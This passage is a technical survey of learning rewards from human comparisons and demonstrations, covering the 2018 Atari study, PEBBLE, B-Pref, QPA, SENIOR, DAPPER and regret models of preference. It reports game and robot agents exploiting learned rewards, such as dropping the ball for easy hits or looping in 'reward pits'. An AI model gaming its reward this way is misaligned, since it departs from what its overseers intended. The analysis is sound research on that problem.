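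Like DQN, the agent trains on stored past experience. The store holds its last million steps and all the demonstrations, which are never deleted. Ibarz and colleagues did not store rewards, because these would go out of date as the reward model changed. Instead, the current reward model scores each batch of steps when the agent draws it from the store.

Some runs also used the demonstrations to train the reward model. A program took each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 pairs, matched it with a random clip of the expert's play, and labelled the expert's clip as better. This produced 1,000 extra labels without human work. These labels can be wrong, since the expert may be doing nothing useful in a given clip, but early in training they will usually be right.

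### Results on nine games

The study covered six of the seven games from the 2017 study, leaving out Space Invaders because it had no demonstrations. The team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, all of which are very hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to cross a room full of ladders and deadly drops to fetch a key before scoring any points.

An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes per game, or about 12 minutes of play for Breakout and 84 for Q\*bert. The full labelling schedule had 6,800 comparisons, which took about nine hours to label, and the reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most of the labels were simulated, and each condition was run three times.

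The table shows average scores. The agent in the third column learned from demonstrations, automatic labels and 6,800 simulated comparisons. The imitation and true-reward scores come from Hester and colleagues.

| Game | Expert | Imitation only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 85 | 310 |
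| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they got. Training on the game's real score instead of comparisons doesn't solve this problem, because an agent can't learn from a reward it never reaches. When Hester and colleagues trained an agent on the real score without demonstrations, it averaged 0.1 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 154 on Private Eye.

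Demonstrations also helped a great deal on Hero and Q\*bert. On Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons beat one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, was enough to improve scores significantly, and half did about as well as the full set.

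Demonstrations lowered the agent's score on Enduro from about 1,600 to 1,200 in the run shown in the table. The expert averaged only 641, and the demonstration loss kept training the agent to copy the expert's choices long after the agent had become the better driver. The automatic labels had a similar effect on Breakout. Good players tunnel through the side of the wall and bounce the ball around behind it. This expert never did, but the labels still trained the reward model to prefer the expert's play.

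The paper describes the agents as superhuman on Pong and Enduro, but only in the sense that they outscored this one expert, who was never ahead at the end of a recorded Pong game. Breakout might also count by that standard, since the agent averaged 85 and the expert's best score was 79. But Breakout scores varied greatly between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered tunnelling.

Ibarz and colleagues are inconsistent about how often their method beat imitation. The count in the abstract is seven games out of nine. In the results section, the method wins on every game except Private Eye, which makes eight, and it wins on six games with every number of comparisons. The count in the discussion is seven again, but for agents with about 1,000 comparisons, so the figure in the abstract may refer to the smallest schedule. On Private Eye, comparisons made the imitating agent much worse unless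 the automatic labels were used as well. Imitation was easy to beat on most of these games. On Pong, for example, the imitating agent scored −20, and the worst possible score is −21.

On Pong and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons did better than agents trained on the true reward, but they did worse on the other seven games. But the true-reward agents had two advantages. Their scores come from their best stretch of 3 million steps, and they saw the reward at every step, while the comparisons covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps.

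Seaquest was the worst failure. The agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air. The team had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and the agent gained more by staying underwater and shooting than it lost by running out of oxygen.

Without demonstrations, the new agent scored 1,600 on Enduro and 100 on Breakout with 6,800 comparisons, while the 2017 agent scored 0 and 20 with 5,500. The new agent did worse than the 2017 agent on BeamRider (3,000 against 10,000) and Q\*bert (5,800 against 13,000), and about the same on Pong and Seaquest. More comparisons didn't reliably improve its scores. With half as many, it did better on BeamRider (4,000) and Q\*bert (7,800).

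### When human guidance backfired

Contractors provided the comparisons in some runs that used demonstrations but no automatic labels. Their labels worked about as well as simulated ones on most games, better only on BeamRider, and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Simple mistakes, which made up 5 to 10 percent of the contractors' answers, account for some of this. When Ibarz and colleagues added random mistakes to the simulated labels, mistakes at this rate made little difference on most games but greatly reduced scores on Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare in that game that most pairs of clips are ties, which probably gives each wrong answer more weight. Timing may also have contributed, since the simulated labeller answered every 100,000 steps, while the contractors labelled clips about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps.

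The other cause was that the contractors tried to help. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalize death, so the agent learned to avoid dying by doing very little. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent learned that dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile because the restart offered an easy hit.

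In the games that are hard to explore, the contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. Ibarz and colleagues had expected this to be an advantage of human feedback, but it created what they call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating the same useless behaviour. The reward model's input is only the last four frames, so it can't distinguish the first approach to a doorway from the fiftieth, and an agent can keep collecting the reward for approaching without ever going through.

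In 2017 the same sort of help had worked, when contractors favoured an upright Ant or any progress towards passing a car in Enduro. Whether a hint helps seems to depend on the easiest way to earn the extra reward. In Enduro, a car that keeps closing in on traffic will end up overtaking it. In Montezuma's Revenge, though, the easiest way to avoid dying is to stay put, which gets the agent no further in the game. This explanation is far from proven, since it rests on a handful of games, most with one human-labelled run, but it suggests that labellers can't be expected to know in advance which hints will help.

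*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) avoids such traps by keeping human judgements out of the reward. People say which of two situations is closer to the goal, and their answers only influence where the agent explores. The agent then learns from its own recordings how to reach each place it has visited, however people judged that place. Bad answers can therefore slow learning but don't change what counts as success. In simulated tasks with simulated answers, this worked better than training on a reward learned from comparisons, and adding five imperfect demonstrations made it considerably faster. In a kitchen task, 2,678 answers from 109 untrained people worked better than simulated ones. The method requires a goal that can be described as a situation to reach, so it suits stacking blocks but not doing a backflip.

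### Ideas that failed

Ibarz and colleagues also list what didn't work. Sharing weights between the policy and the reward model, or copying them from one to the other, made training unstable. They tried this because both models have to learn to process images from scratch. Distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of possible future rewards instead of the average, also made training unstable. Semi-supervised training on unlabelled frames had stability problems too. Asking for comparisons between two clips of the expert made no difference.

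Gradually removing the demonstration loss raised scores on Enduro but lowered them on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent apparently still needed the expert demonstrations late in training.

The team also found by accident that the agent was sensitive to small visual differences. They had blacked out the on-screen score in slightly different places in the demonstrations and in the agent's own frames. This alone cut the agent's scores to zero on the games that depended most on demonstrations. Adding noise and regularisation to make the agent more robust hurt its performance.

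### Combining the two since 2018

Later researchers found similar benefits outside Atari. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) used demonstrations to rule out unlikely reward functions before asking for any comparisons. This took significantly fewer questions than comparisons alone, and users preferred it to inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, 2020) extended the approach with a way to decide when to use each kind of feedback.

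Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) say in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that the standard approach is now to learn from demonstrations first and comparisons second. They think this is wasteful because a reward model may forget what it learned from the demonstrations once it moves on to comparisons. Throughout training, their algorithm, LEOPARD, ranks every demonstration above everything the agent does. The automatic labels in the 2018 study did this only for the first batch of clips. On four control tasks, with 16 runs each and simulated feedback, LEOPARD beat the two-stage method by a wide margin. The two-stage method differs from the 2018 system, which kept its demonstrations in the store until the end of training. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) reports a similar advantage for learning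 from both at once in language models.

Using more kinds of feedback doesn't always improve results. When Brown and colleagues kept the total amount of feedback comparable, demonstrations alone did best on two of the four tasks. Metz and colleagues averaged reward models trained on six kinds of feedback. The combination matched the best single kind on a running robot but was no better than average on a walking one.

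There is now some theory as well. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that first imitates $n$ demonstrations and then learns from $T$ comparisons, trying only policies close to the imitated one. They proved that its total shortfall from the best policy over those $T$ rounds grows no faster than

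$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1 + \frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest step that the expert ever takes. With 1,000 comparisons, going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 cuts the first term by about 60 percent and the second by 90 percent. In four small control tasks, the combination also beat imitation alone and comparisons alone.

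The proof assumes that the demonstrations come from the best possible policy. But the Enduro expert drove poorly, so an agent limited to policies close to the expert's could miss the good ones.

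## Getting by with fewer human comparisons

Demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed, but only for tasks that someone can perform. Most later work on saving labels doesn't use demonstrations. Researchers have tried to choose more informative comparisons and to get more training out of each answer, and some have automated the labelling. Several of these methods save many labels in simulation, but few researchers have checked whether they save as many with real people.

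### Asking where the reward models disagree

Many comparisons barely change the reward model because it already predicts the labeller's answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid these by drawing ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed. Each of the three reward models in the ensemble predicted how likely a labeller was to prefer the first clip, and labellers then compared the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

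Suppose the three models put the probability that a person prefers the first clip at 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. The variance is high, at 0.135. At most one of the models can be right, so a person's answer should correct the others. For another pair, all three put the probability at 0.50. The variance is zero and the system skips the pair, although the answer is just as hard to predict. Skipping it makes sense because the two clips are probably about equally good, and a person would choose more or less at random.

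Choosing clips by disagreement didn't work reliably. The 2017 team compared it with random choice and found that it made the agent worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues tried it again for their 2018 Atari study. They found no improvement over random choice, and the ensemble slowed the reward model's updates, so they went back to picking clips at random.

### What an answer is worth

Disagreement shows where the reward models' predictions are uncertain, but some of that uncertainty doesn't affect the agent's behavior. For example, if a robot has already learned to run, the models might still disagree about which of two ways of lying on its back is better. A human's answer would improve the reward model but leave the policy unchanged.

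Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to choose questions by their expected value of information, which is how much better the agent should get from hearing the answer. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$, one can write it as

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\, J(\pi_{q,y}) - J(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{q,y}$ is the policy after training on a reward model that has learned answer $y$, and $J$ is the expected total reward. The question about the robot on its back scores zero, because both answers lead to the same policy.

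Scoring 100 pairs this way would require refitting the reward model and retraining the policy 200 times, once for each possible answer to each question. Akrour's group could approximate a similar quantity in 2012 because their scores were linear and they represented each demonstration as a short list of numbers. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) point out in *PEBBLE* that with neural networks, the calculation has to cover every trajectory the updated policy might produce. Researchers therefore settle for questions that are likely to change the reward model, and hope that the policy improves too.

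Disagreement also doesn't measure how easily a person can answer a question. The ideal question is easy for the person as well as hard for the reward model. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, give the example of a clip in which a robot arm hardly moves. The reward models may be very unsure about it, so the system shows it to a person, who learns little from watching it and may well give a wrong answer.

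### PEBBLE

PEBBLE, from the University of California, Berkeley, reduces two kinds of waste in the 2017 system. That system's first comparisons show people an untrained robot moving at random, which gives them little to judge. Its learning algorithms also discard each batch of experience soon after using it, so the agent needs a lot of new experience to benefit from people's feedback.

To improve the first questions, PEBBLE begins with 10,000 steps of exploration, without a labeller or a reward model. The agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

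$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, a list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities, and $s^k$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the situations in the agent's stored experience. Doubling the distance to that neighbour adds about 0.69 to the reward. An agent trained on this reward learns to move in many different ways, so people can judge distinct behaviours in the first clips. The 2018 Atari study used demonstrations for this purpose.

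After that, PEBBLE alternates between collecting human comparisons and training the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience many times. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step, so a few new comparisons can change what the agent learns from all its past experience.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated robots, a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged walker, with a simulated labeller that made no mistakes. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on all three robots. For the two-legged walker, this meant 140 comparisons every 20,000 steps. The baseline was the 2017 method with a newer policy gradient algorithm, PPO, and it fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with up to 2,100 comparisons. This test is fair because it measures each method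 against its own learning algorithm, so SAC's advantage over PPO doesn't count in PEBBLE's favour.

PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, but it took many more labels, from 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. At four seconds per answer, 50,000 comparisons would take a person about 55 hours, so even a method that needs far fewer comparisons than its predecessor can still need too many for people to provide.

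On the four-legged robot, recalculating the stored rewards greatly improved performance, and the exploration phase improved it further. Exploration also helped the 2017 method on both walking robots, so researchers can use it without the rest of PEBBLE.

The choice of questions had a less consistent effect. Lee and colleagues compared random choice with disagreement and a related measure, entropy, which favours pairs for which the reward model's prediction is least certain. Both measures beat random choice on the four-legged robot, but neither helped on the cheetah or the two-legged walker, and they made little difference on the arm's simpler tasks. The choice of questions may matter little when the task is easy.

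### Labellers who make mistakes

A labeller who always prefers the clip with the higher true reward is a poor stand-in for a person. The B-Pref benchmark, also from Berkeley, adds faults to the simulated labeller one at a time. In its general form, the labeller prefers clip $i$ to clip $j$ with probability

$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^i\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^i\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^j\right)},$$

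where $H$ is the number of steps in a clip and $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the labeller picks the better clip. At $\beta = 0$ the answers are random, and as $\beta$ grows they become perfect. The discount $\gamma$ makes the labeller short-sighted by giving more weight to the end of the clip. At the benchmark's setting of 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two thirds of the weight.

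Lee and colleagues built five faulty labellers from these parts. The first answers with noise, at $\beta = 1$; the second gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, however easy the choice; the third is short-sighted; the fourth refuses to answer when both clips are poor; and the fifth calls a tie when two clips are close. People's answers probably get worse as they tire over a long session, but none of the five labellers simulates this.

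PEBBLE and the 2017 method both worked well with a labeller that could declare ties and with one that could refuse to answer. On the four-legged robot, these two labellers were even more useful than the perfect one, probably because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips adds little. But both methods often did badly when the labeller gave wrong answers. Training the reward model to be slightly less sure of every label, a standard remedy, didn't help.

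Mistakes in up to 10 percent of answers did little harm to most of the 2018 Atari agents, which learned from thousands of labels. When a method uses only a few hundred, each wrong answer has a larger effect. PEBBLE's published loss also omits the 2017 system's allowance for random answers.

B-Pref also tested a broader set of ways to choose questions, using the four-legged robot and 2,000 comparisons. Choosing by disagreement or entropy worked best. Choosing pairs to cover as wide a range of behaviour as possible worked no better than choosing at random and took longer to compute. When the system chose questions by uncertainty, the labeller that can call ties called more of them, yet the agents trained on those answers scored higher. Evidently a pair can be worth asking about even if the answer is "about the same", because that answer corrects a reward model that predicted a clear winner.

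### Questions about what the agent does now

PEBBLE draws its questions from a large store of past behaviour, much of it nothing like what the agent does now. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this wastes a large share of the labels.

Hu and colleagues illustrated this with a point that has to travel across a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most one unit in each direction per step. The labeller answered only eight questions, each comparing two five-step clips. When the system chose questions at random or by disagreement, the clips mostly came from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited. When it asked only about recent behaviour, the agent learned to reach the goal faster. On the walking and running robots, they found that the current policy was very unlikely to take the actions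 shown in PEBBLE's questions.

As a simple remedy, Hu and colleagues drew questions from only the last ten trajectories on most tasks, where the standard version of PEBBLE uses the last 100. They chose at random within those ten, with a single reward model and no measure of uncertainty. Their full method, QPA, also draws half of the policy's training data from recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips that keep the original label.

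A bound helps to explain why this might work. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the reward model on the steps the current policy takes, and $\alpha$ the average error in the agent's estimate of future reward on those steps, given the learned reward. Then the total error in valuing the current policy's actions is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies the reward model's error by 100, but it counts only errors about things the agent does. It doesn't cover finding a better policy, which requires the agent to judge actions it doesn't take yet and so might call for some questions about other behaviour. Hu and colleagues tested this by drawing 20 or 50 percent of the questions from the whole store, and the agents did worse.

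The table gives average final scores over five runs with an error-free simulated labeller. SURF needs fewer labels from the labeller because the reward model labels extra pairs itself when its confidence is high.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
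| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

The gain on the two-legged robot is large and convincing. Adding only the new way of choosing questions to PEBBLE also helped considerably there and on the cheetah, so the other two changes can't account for the whole gain. The results on the arm are much weaker evidence, because PEBBLE's success rate at opening the door varied by 40 percentage points from run to run, about eight times the gap between PEBBLE and QPA. Choosing questions well doesn't make up for having too few of them, as on the humanoid, where all three methods failed with 5,000 comparisons.

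Ni and colleagues later ran both methods on six arm tasks, with 250 or 1,000 comparisons per task. PEBBLE and QPA each succeeded 53 percent of the time on average. QPA was far better at pressing a handle (80 percent against 42) and far worse at closing a window (26 against 60). Asking about recent behaviour therefore seems to work more reliably for walking robots than for arms. An arm that has settled into a useless routine may need feedback on other behaviour.

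Hu and colleagues' finding can't explain the earliest failures of choosing comparisons by disagreement, although they present it as an explanation of why the approach had so often disappointed, including in 2018. They note that methods like the 2017 one don't have this problem, since their comparisons are drawn from what the policy has just done. The 2018 agent did train on old experience, but its comparisons came from the latest 100,000 steps. Something else must have gone wrong in those two studies. The uncertainty estimate may have been poor, for example, because three models trained on overlapping sets of the same comparisons can easily share a mistake, which their disagreement would not reveal.

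### Clips that are easy to tell apart

Two methods from 2025 choose questions to suit the labeller. SENIOR looks at how the robot's hand moves. It draws random pairs of clips and keeps the 30 percent with the most motion, using the score

$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_{p \in \sigma^0} \hat{f}_{\sigma^0}(p) + \sum_{p \in \sigma^1} \hat{f}_{\sigma^1}(p)},$$

where $\hat{f}_{\sigma}(p)$ estimates how crowded the positions in clip $\sigma$ are around position $p$. A hand that stays in one spot produces a high density and so a low score. From the remaining pairs, SENIOR picks those in which the two hands move in the most different directions. It also gives the agent a bonus for visiting places that are common in the labelled clips but that it has rarely visited itself.

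On the six arm tasks, adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised average success from 53 to 86 percent. Adding it to MRN raised average success from 54 to 97 percent. MRN is a method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates predict the answers. With SENIOR and MRN combined, the arm locked a door almost every time after 250 comparisons, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Both parts of SENIOR helped, though the choice of clips mattered more on the lock and the exploration bonus more on the handle.

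These are the largest savings among the recent methods, but they don't support Ni and colleagues' explanation. The labeller was a program that compared true rewards, so no pair was hard to tell apart. The gain must have come from something else, perhaps because clips with more motion are more relevant to the task. If SENIOR also makes questions easier for people, its advantage could be larger with human labellers, but nobody has measured that. When Ni and colleagues made 10 percent of the answers wrong on two of the tasks, success dropped sharply.

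Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, start from a different observation. When a policy improves in small steps, its clips all look alike, and people often can't say which is better. DAPPER therefore trains a new policy from scratch after every ten questions and asks people to compare it with earlier ones. When the labeller can't decide, the system records this and trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict which pairs people can tell apart. Each new policy then trains on

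$$r = (1-\beta)\,R^H + \beta\,R^D,$$

where $R^H$ is the reward learned from people's preferences and $R^D$ is the discriminator's estimate of how easily people could tell the new policy from the old ones. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in B-Pref.) At the published value of 0.6, the agent has more to gain from being easy to tell apart than from being good, at least if the two rewards are on the same scale.

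The discriminator also affects which earlier policy the new one is paired with. The probability of choosing an earlier policy is proportional to $e^{\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the predicted chance that people can tell the two apart. The published value of $\alpha$ is 0.001, so a pair that people could certainly tell apart is only 0.1 percent more likely to be chosen than one they certainly couldn't, which makes the choice practically random. If that value is right, the benefit comes almost entirely from training policies to be different rather than from selecting pairs.

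In simulation, a four-legged robot had to learn a target body height and tilt. The simulated labeller couldn't choose between two policies that were about equally far from the target. With the strictest threshold for telling policies apart, methods that compared clips from a single policy failed to learn the posture within 2,000 questions. DAPPER learned it, but needed over three times as many questions without $R^D$. DAPPER still had an advantage when the labeller could tell every pair apart, which Kadokawa and colleagues attribute to starting each policy from scratch.

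DAPPER's reward model learns nothing from undecided answers, whereas the 2017 system also learned from ties, so part of DAPPER's advantage depends on how a system treats ties. DAPPER also needs more computing to reduce the number of comparisons, because 200 questions require training 20 policies from scratch. That trade-off makes sense if the simulator is fast and the labeller is expensive, but it is unworkable on a physical robot that has to learn in real time.

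### Planning, prior knowledge and old data

The other approaches give the agent more to work with between questions. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, have the agent learn a model of its environment and plan ahead in it. Before each action, it imagines many short sequences of actions and looks for the highest value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\right) + \gamma^H \left(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\right).$$

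Here $H$ is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, $\mu^r$ is the predicted reward and $\mu^q$ is the predicted value of everything after the plan ends. The $\sigma$ terms are the ensembles' uncertainties about the reward, the environment's behaviour and that later value. The algorithm tunes the weights $\lambda$ during training. Suppose one plan has a predicted total of 5.0 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has 4.5 with an uncertainty of 2. With a weight of 0.5 on the uncertainty, they score 5.25 and 5.5, so the agent tries the second and finds out how good it is. Once the comparisons run out, the agent stops planning and follows its learned policy.

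When choosing clips for people to compare, UBP2 similarly favours those whose predicted reward is high but uncertain. It searches all stored experience, which Hu and colleagues advise against. Favouring high reward should exclude most of the old clips of flailing, since clips with low predicted reward are unlikely to be chosen.

In most of its simulated arm tasks, UBP2 succeeded after fewer steps in the environment than methods without a model of the environment and than planning without the uncertainty terms. Fewer steps does not necessarily mean fewer human answers. UBP2 also has a theoretical guarantee that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks as training goes on, but this depends on smoothness assumptions about the reward and the environment that would be hard to check for a real task.

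Prior knowledge can replace some questions altogether. *Residual Reward Models*, the 2025 study whose volunteers answered with the arrow keys, splits the reward into two parts:

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r_{\text{prior}}(s,a) + r_{\text{learned}}(s,a)$$

The first part is a person's best guess at the reward, or one inferred from demonstrations, so only the correction has to be learned from comparisons. If the guess already rewards an arm for moving towards a drawer handle, people don't have to answer comparisons to teach that. The method still helped even when the researchers reversed the sign of the guess, so that it rewarded the wrong thing. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than the guess being correct, perhaps from giving the agent a strong reason to move before the first answers arrive.

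Other systems reuse old data. Nabail and colleagues describe one that starts with a reward model trained on similar tasks and adapts it to a new task, and another that uses recordings to learn how the environment behaves before it learns the reward. The earlier tasks may have needed human labels too, but one set of labels can serve many new tasks. UBP2 deliberately uses no earlier data, so it is a harder test of learning from few comparisons, but people who already have recordings are less likely to choose it.

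### Tests with people and on real robots

A program gave the answers in nearly all of these experiments, and people did so only in small tests. Lee, Smith and Abbeel labelled clips for PEBBLE themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 comparisons, a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and Hopper to do a backflip with 50. The 2017 team needed about 900 comparisons for its backflip.

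That is an impressive drop, but like the 2017 team, they did not measure the quality of the flips. The result with the two-legged robot is more telling. It had learned to get top scores on the benchmark's own reward by walking on one leg, but with 200 human comparisons it learned to walk on both.

Kadokawa and colleagues used people to check their simulated labeller. Five participants watched 105 pairs of videos of the four-legged robot, next to a reference video of the target posture, and chose the closer match or said they couldn't decide. When the two policies were about equally far from the target, participants couldn't decide in around 60 percent of cases. They could always decide once the difference passed 0.4 on the researchers' scale. When they chose, they were right more than 80 percent of the time, even on the hardest pairs. Each answer took about seven seconds. These results support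 the assumption that people struggle with similar clips, and show roughly where the difficulty begins. They don't show that people could train a robot with fewer answers using DAPPER, because the comparison with other methods used the simulated labeller's answers.

In the tests on physical robots, no person judged the clips the policies learned from. Ni and colleagues trained the policies in simulation, with simulated labels, and ran the best one from each method 20 times on a real arm. SENIOR opened a door 85 percent of the time, against 30 to 55 percent for the other methods, and closed a box 60 percent of the time, against 10 to 35 percent. In simulation, all the methods had opened the door at least 95 percent of the time, so the policies trained with SENIOR evidently coped better with real-world noise.

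A fairly simple experiment would fill the gap. It would test several methods with untrained people, give each person the same number of minutes, and include enough runs to average out luck. Minutes would be a better measure than comparisons, since a method that needs half as many comparisons saves no time if each takes twice as long to answer.

### A machine in the labeller's place

A program can only answer from the true reward if somebody has written one, and the method is meant for tasks where nobody has. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) instead used a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, as the labeller. In place of a written reward, the model needs only a person's one-sentence description of the goal, such as opening a drawer. It receives two images of the scene and first describes how each relates to the goal. Given a second prompt, it uses this analysis to choose the first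 image, the second, or no clear difference. The system discards the undecided pairs and trains a reward model on the rest, much as in 2017.

The researchers asked these models for comparisons because the models' scores for single images were noisy and inconsistent, a problem the 2017 team had also found with scores from people. The comparisons were more accurate when one image showed much more progress than the other. The images get more alike as the agent improves, so the labels are least reliable when the agent needs fine distinctions. Single images also leave out motion, so a picture of a robot upside down in the air doesn't show whether it is flipping backwards or forwards.

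*PRIMT* (2025) tries to make machine answers more reliable by combining a language model that reads a description of the movement with a vision-language model that views it. It also adds synthesised behaviour so that the early questions have clearer answers. On eight simulated tasks, it did better than methods that relied on a single kind of model. Each model can correct the other's mistakes, but both will be wrong if the description of the goal leaves out something important.

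When a model makes the comparisons from a one-sentence description of the goal, it is unclear whose preferences the agent learns. Whoever wrote the sentence sets the goal, but the model fills in what the sentence leaves open, and its notion of a tidy table or a natural walk reflects the data and training choices of the company that built it. The 2017 contractors also worked from a sentence or two and filled in the rest themselves, but they were several people with different habits, and the team could ask them why they had chosen a clip. A single model can repeat the same misreading in every answer, and unlike the random mistakes in B-Pref, such errors don't cancel out as more labels are collected.

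This hardly matters for a goal that everyone would recognise, such as an open drawer, and a machine labeller does reduce the number of human comparisons needed. It matters far more for behaviour like the backflip, where the person knows what looks right but can't fully describe it. Comparisons were meant to make such tasks teachable. A machine labeller can still judge the obvious pairs, but a person has to judge some of the close ones, or the agent will learn a backflip that fits the model's labels rather than the person's preferences.

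## Whether people choose by summed reward

Nearly all the methods so far assume that people comparing two clips tend to favour the one with more reward. The 2017 formula builds in this assumption by comparing only the summed rewards of the two clips. It leaves out how good the agent's position was at the start of each clip and what the agent can still achieve afterwards.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge a clip by the quality of the decisions in it rather than by its summed reward. (Two of them, Knox and Stone, had built TAMER, which relied on its trainers to look ahead.) If they are right, the usual method misinterprets people's answers, and collecting more answers won't fix that.

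### Regret

Judging a decision requires knowing what else the agent could have achieved. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward an agent can expect from situation $s$ onwards if it makes the best possible decisions. A clip that starts in $s_0$, ends in $s_k$ and has summed reward $R$ then has

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \big(R + V^*(s_k)\big).$$

The first term is the best total available when the clip starts, and the bracket is the best total still available after the agent's moves. The difference is how much those moves lowered the best available total. Regret is zero if every decision was perfect and positive if the agent made mistakes. Knox and colleagues predicted which clip a person would choose by applying the same logistic function as in 2017 to the difference in regret.

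Suppose an agent starts five steps from a goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. Its best possible total reward is −5.

| Clip | Summed reward | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The sums are equal, so the 2017 formula predicts that people choose each clip 50 percent of the time. With regrets of 0 and 4, the regret model predicts that they choose the first clip about 98 percent of the time. Anyone who understood the task would surely choose it too. Summed reward has the same problem in chess or football, where the score doesn't change for long stretches.

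Summed reward can even rank the worse clip higher. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first clip then has a summed reward of 0 and the second −1, so under the 2017 formula people are more likely to prefer the first, even though that car is about to hit the wall. If the first driver could have stayed safe when the clip began but can no longer avoid the crash when it ends, that clip has a regret of 100. The second has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best possible outcome.

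When chance plays a part, a good decision can turn out badly. Knox and colleagues therefore add up the regret of each decision,

$$V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then playing perfectly. The negative of this quantity is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)$. It is 0 for the best action and below 0 for every other action.

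Suppose a \$2 lottery ticket has a one in a million chance of winning \$1 million. The ticket is worth \$1 on average, so buying it has a regret of 1, even if it wins. The change-in-expected-return model, which *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* treats as a separate model, counts the luck as well. It scores a clip by

$$\big(R + V^*(s_k)\big) - V^*(s_0),$$

which is 999,998 for the winning ticket and −2 for a losing one. In a world without chance, this is exactly the negative of regret, so an experiment there can't tell the two models apart.

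### What unlimited answers could teach

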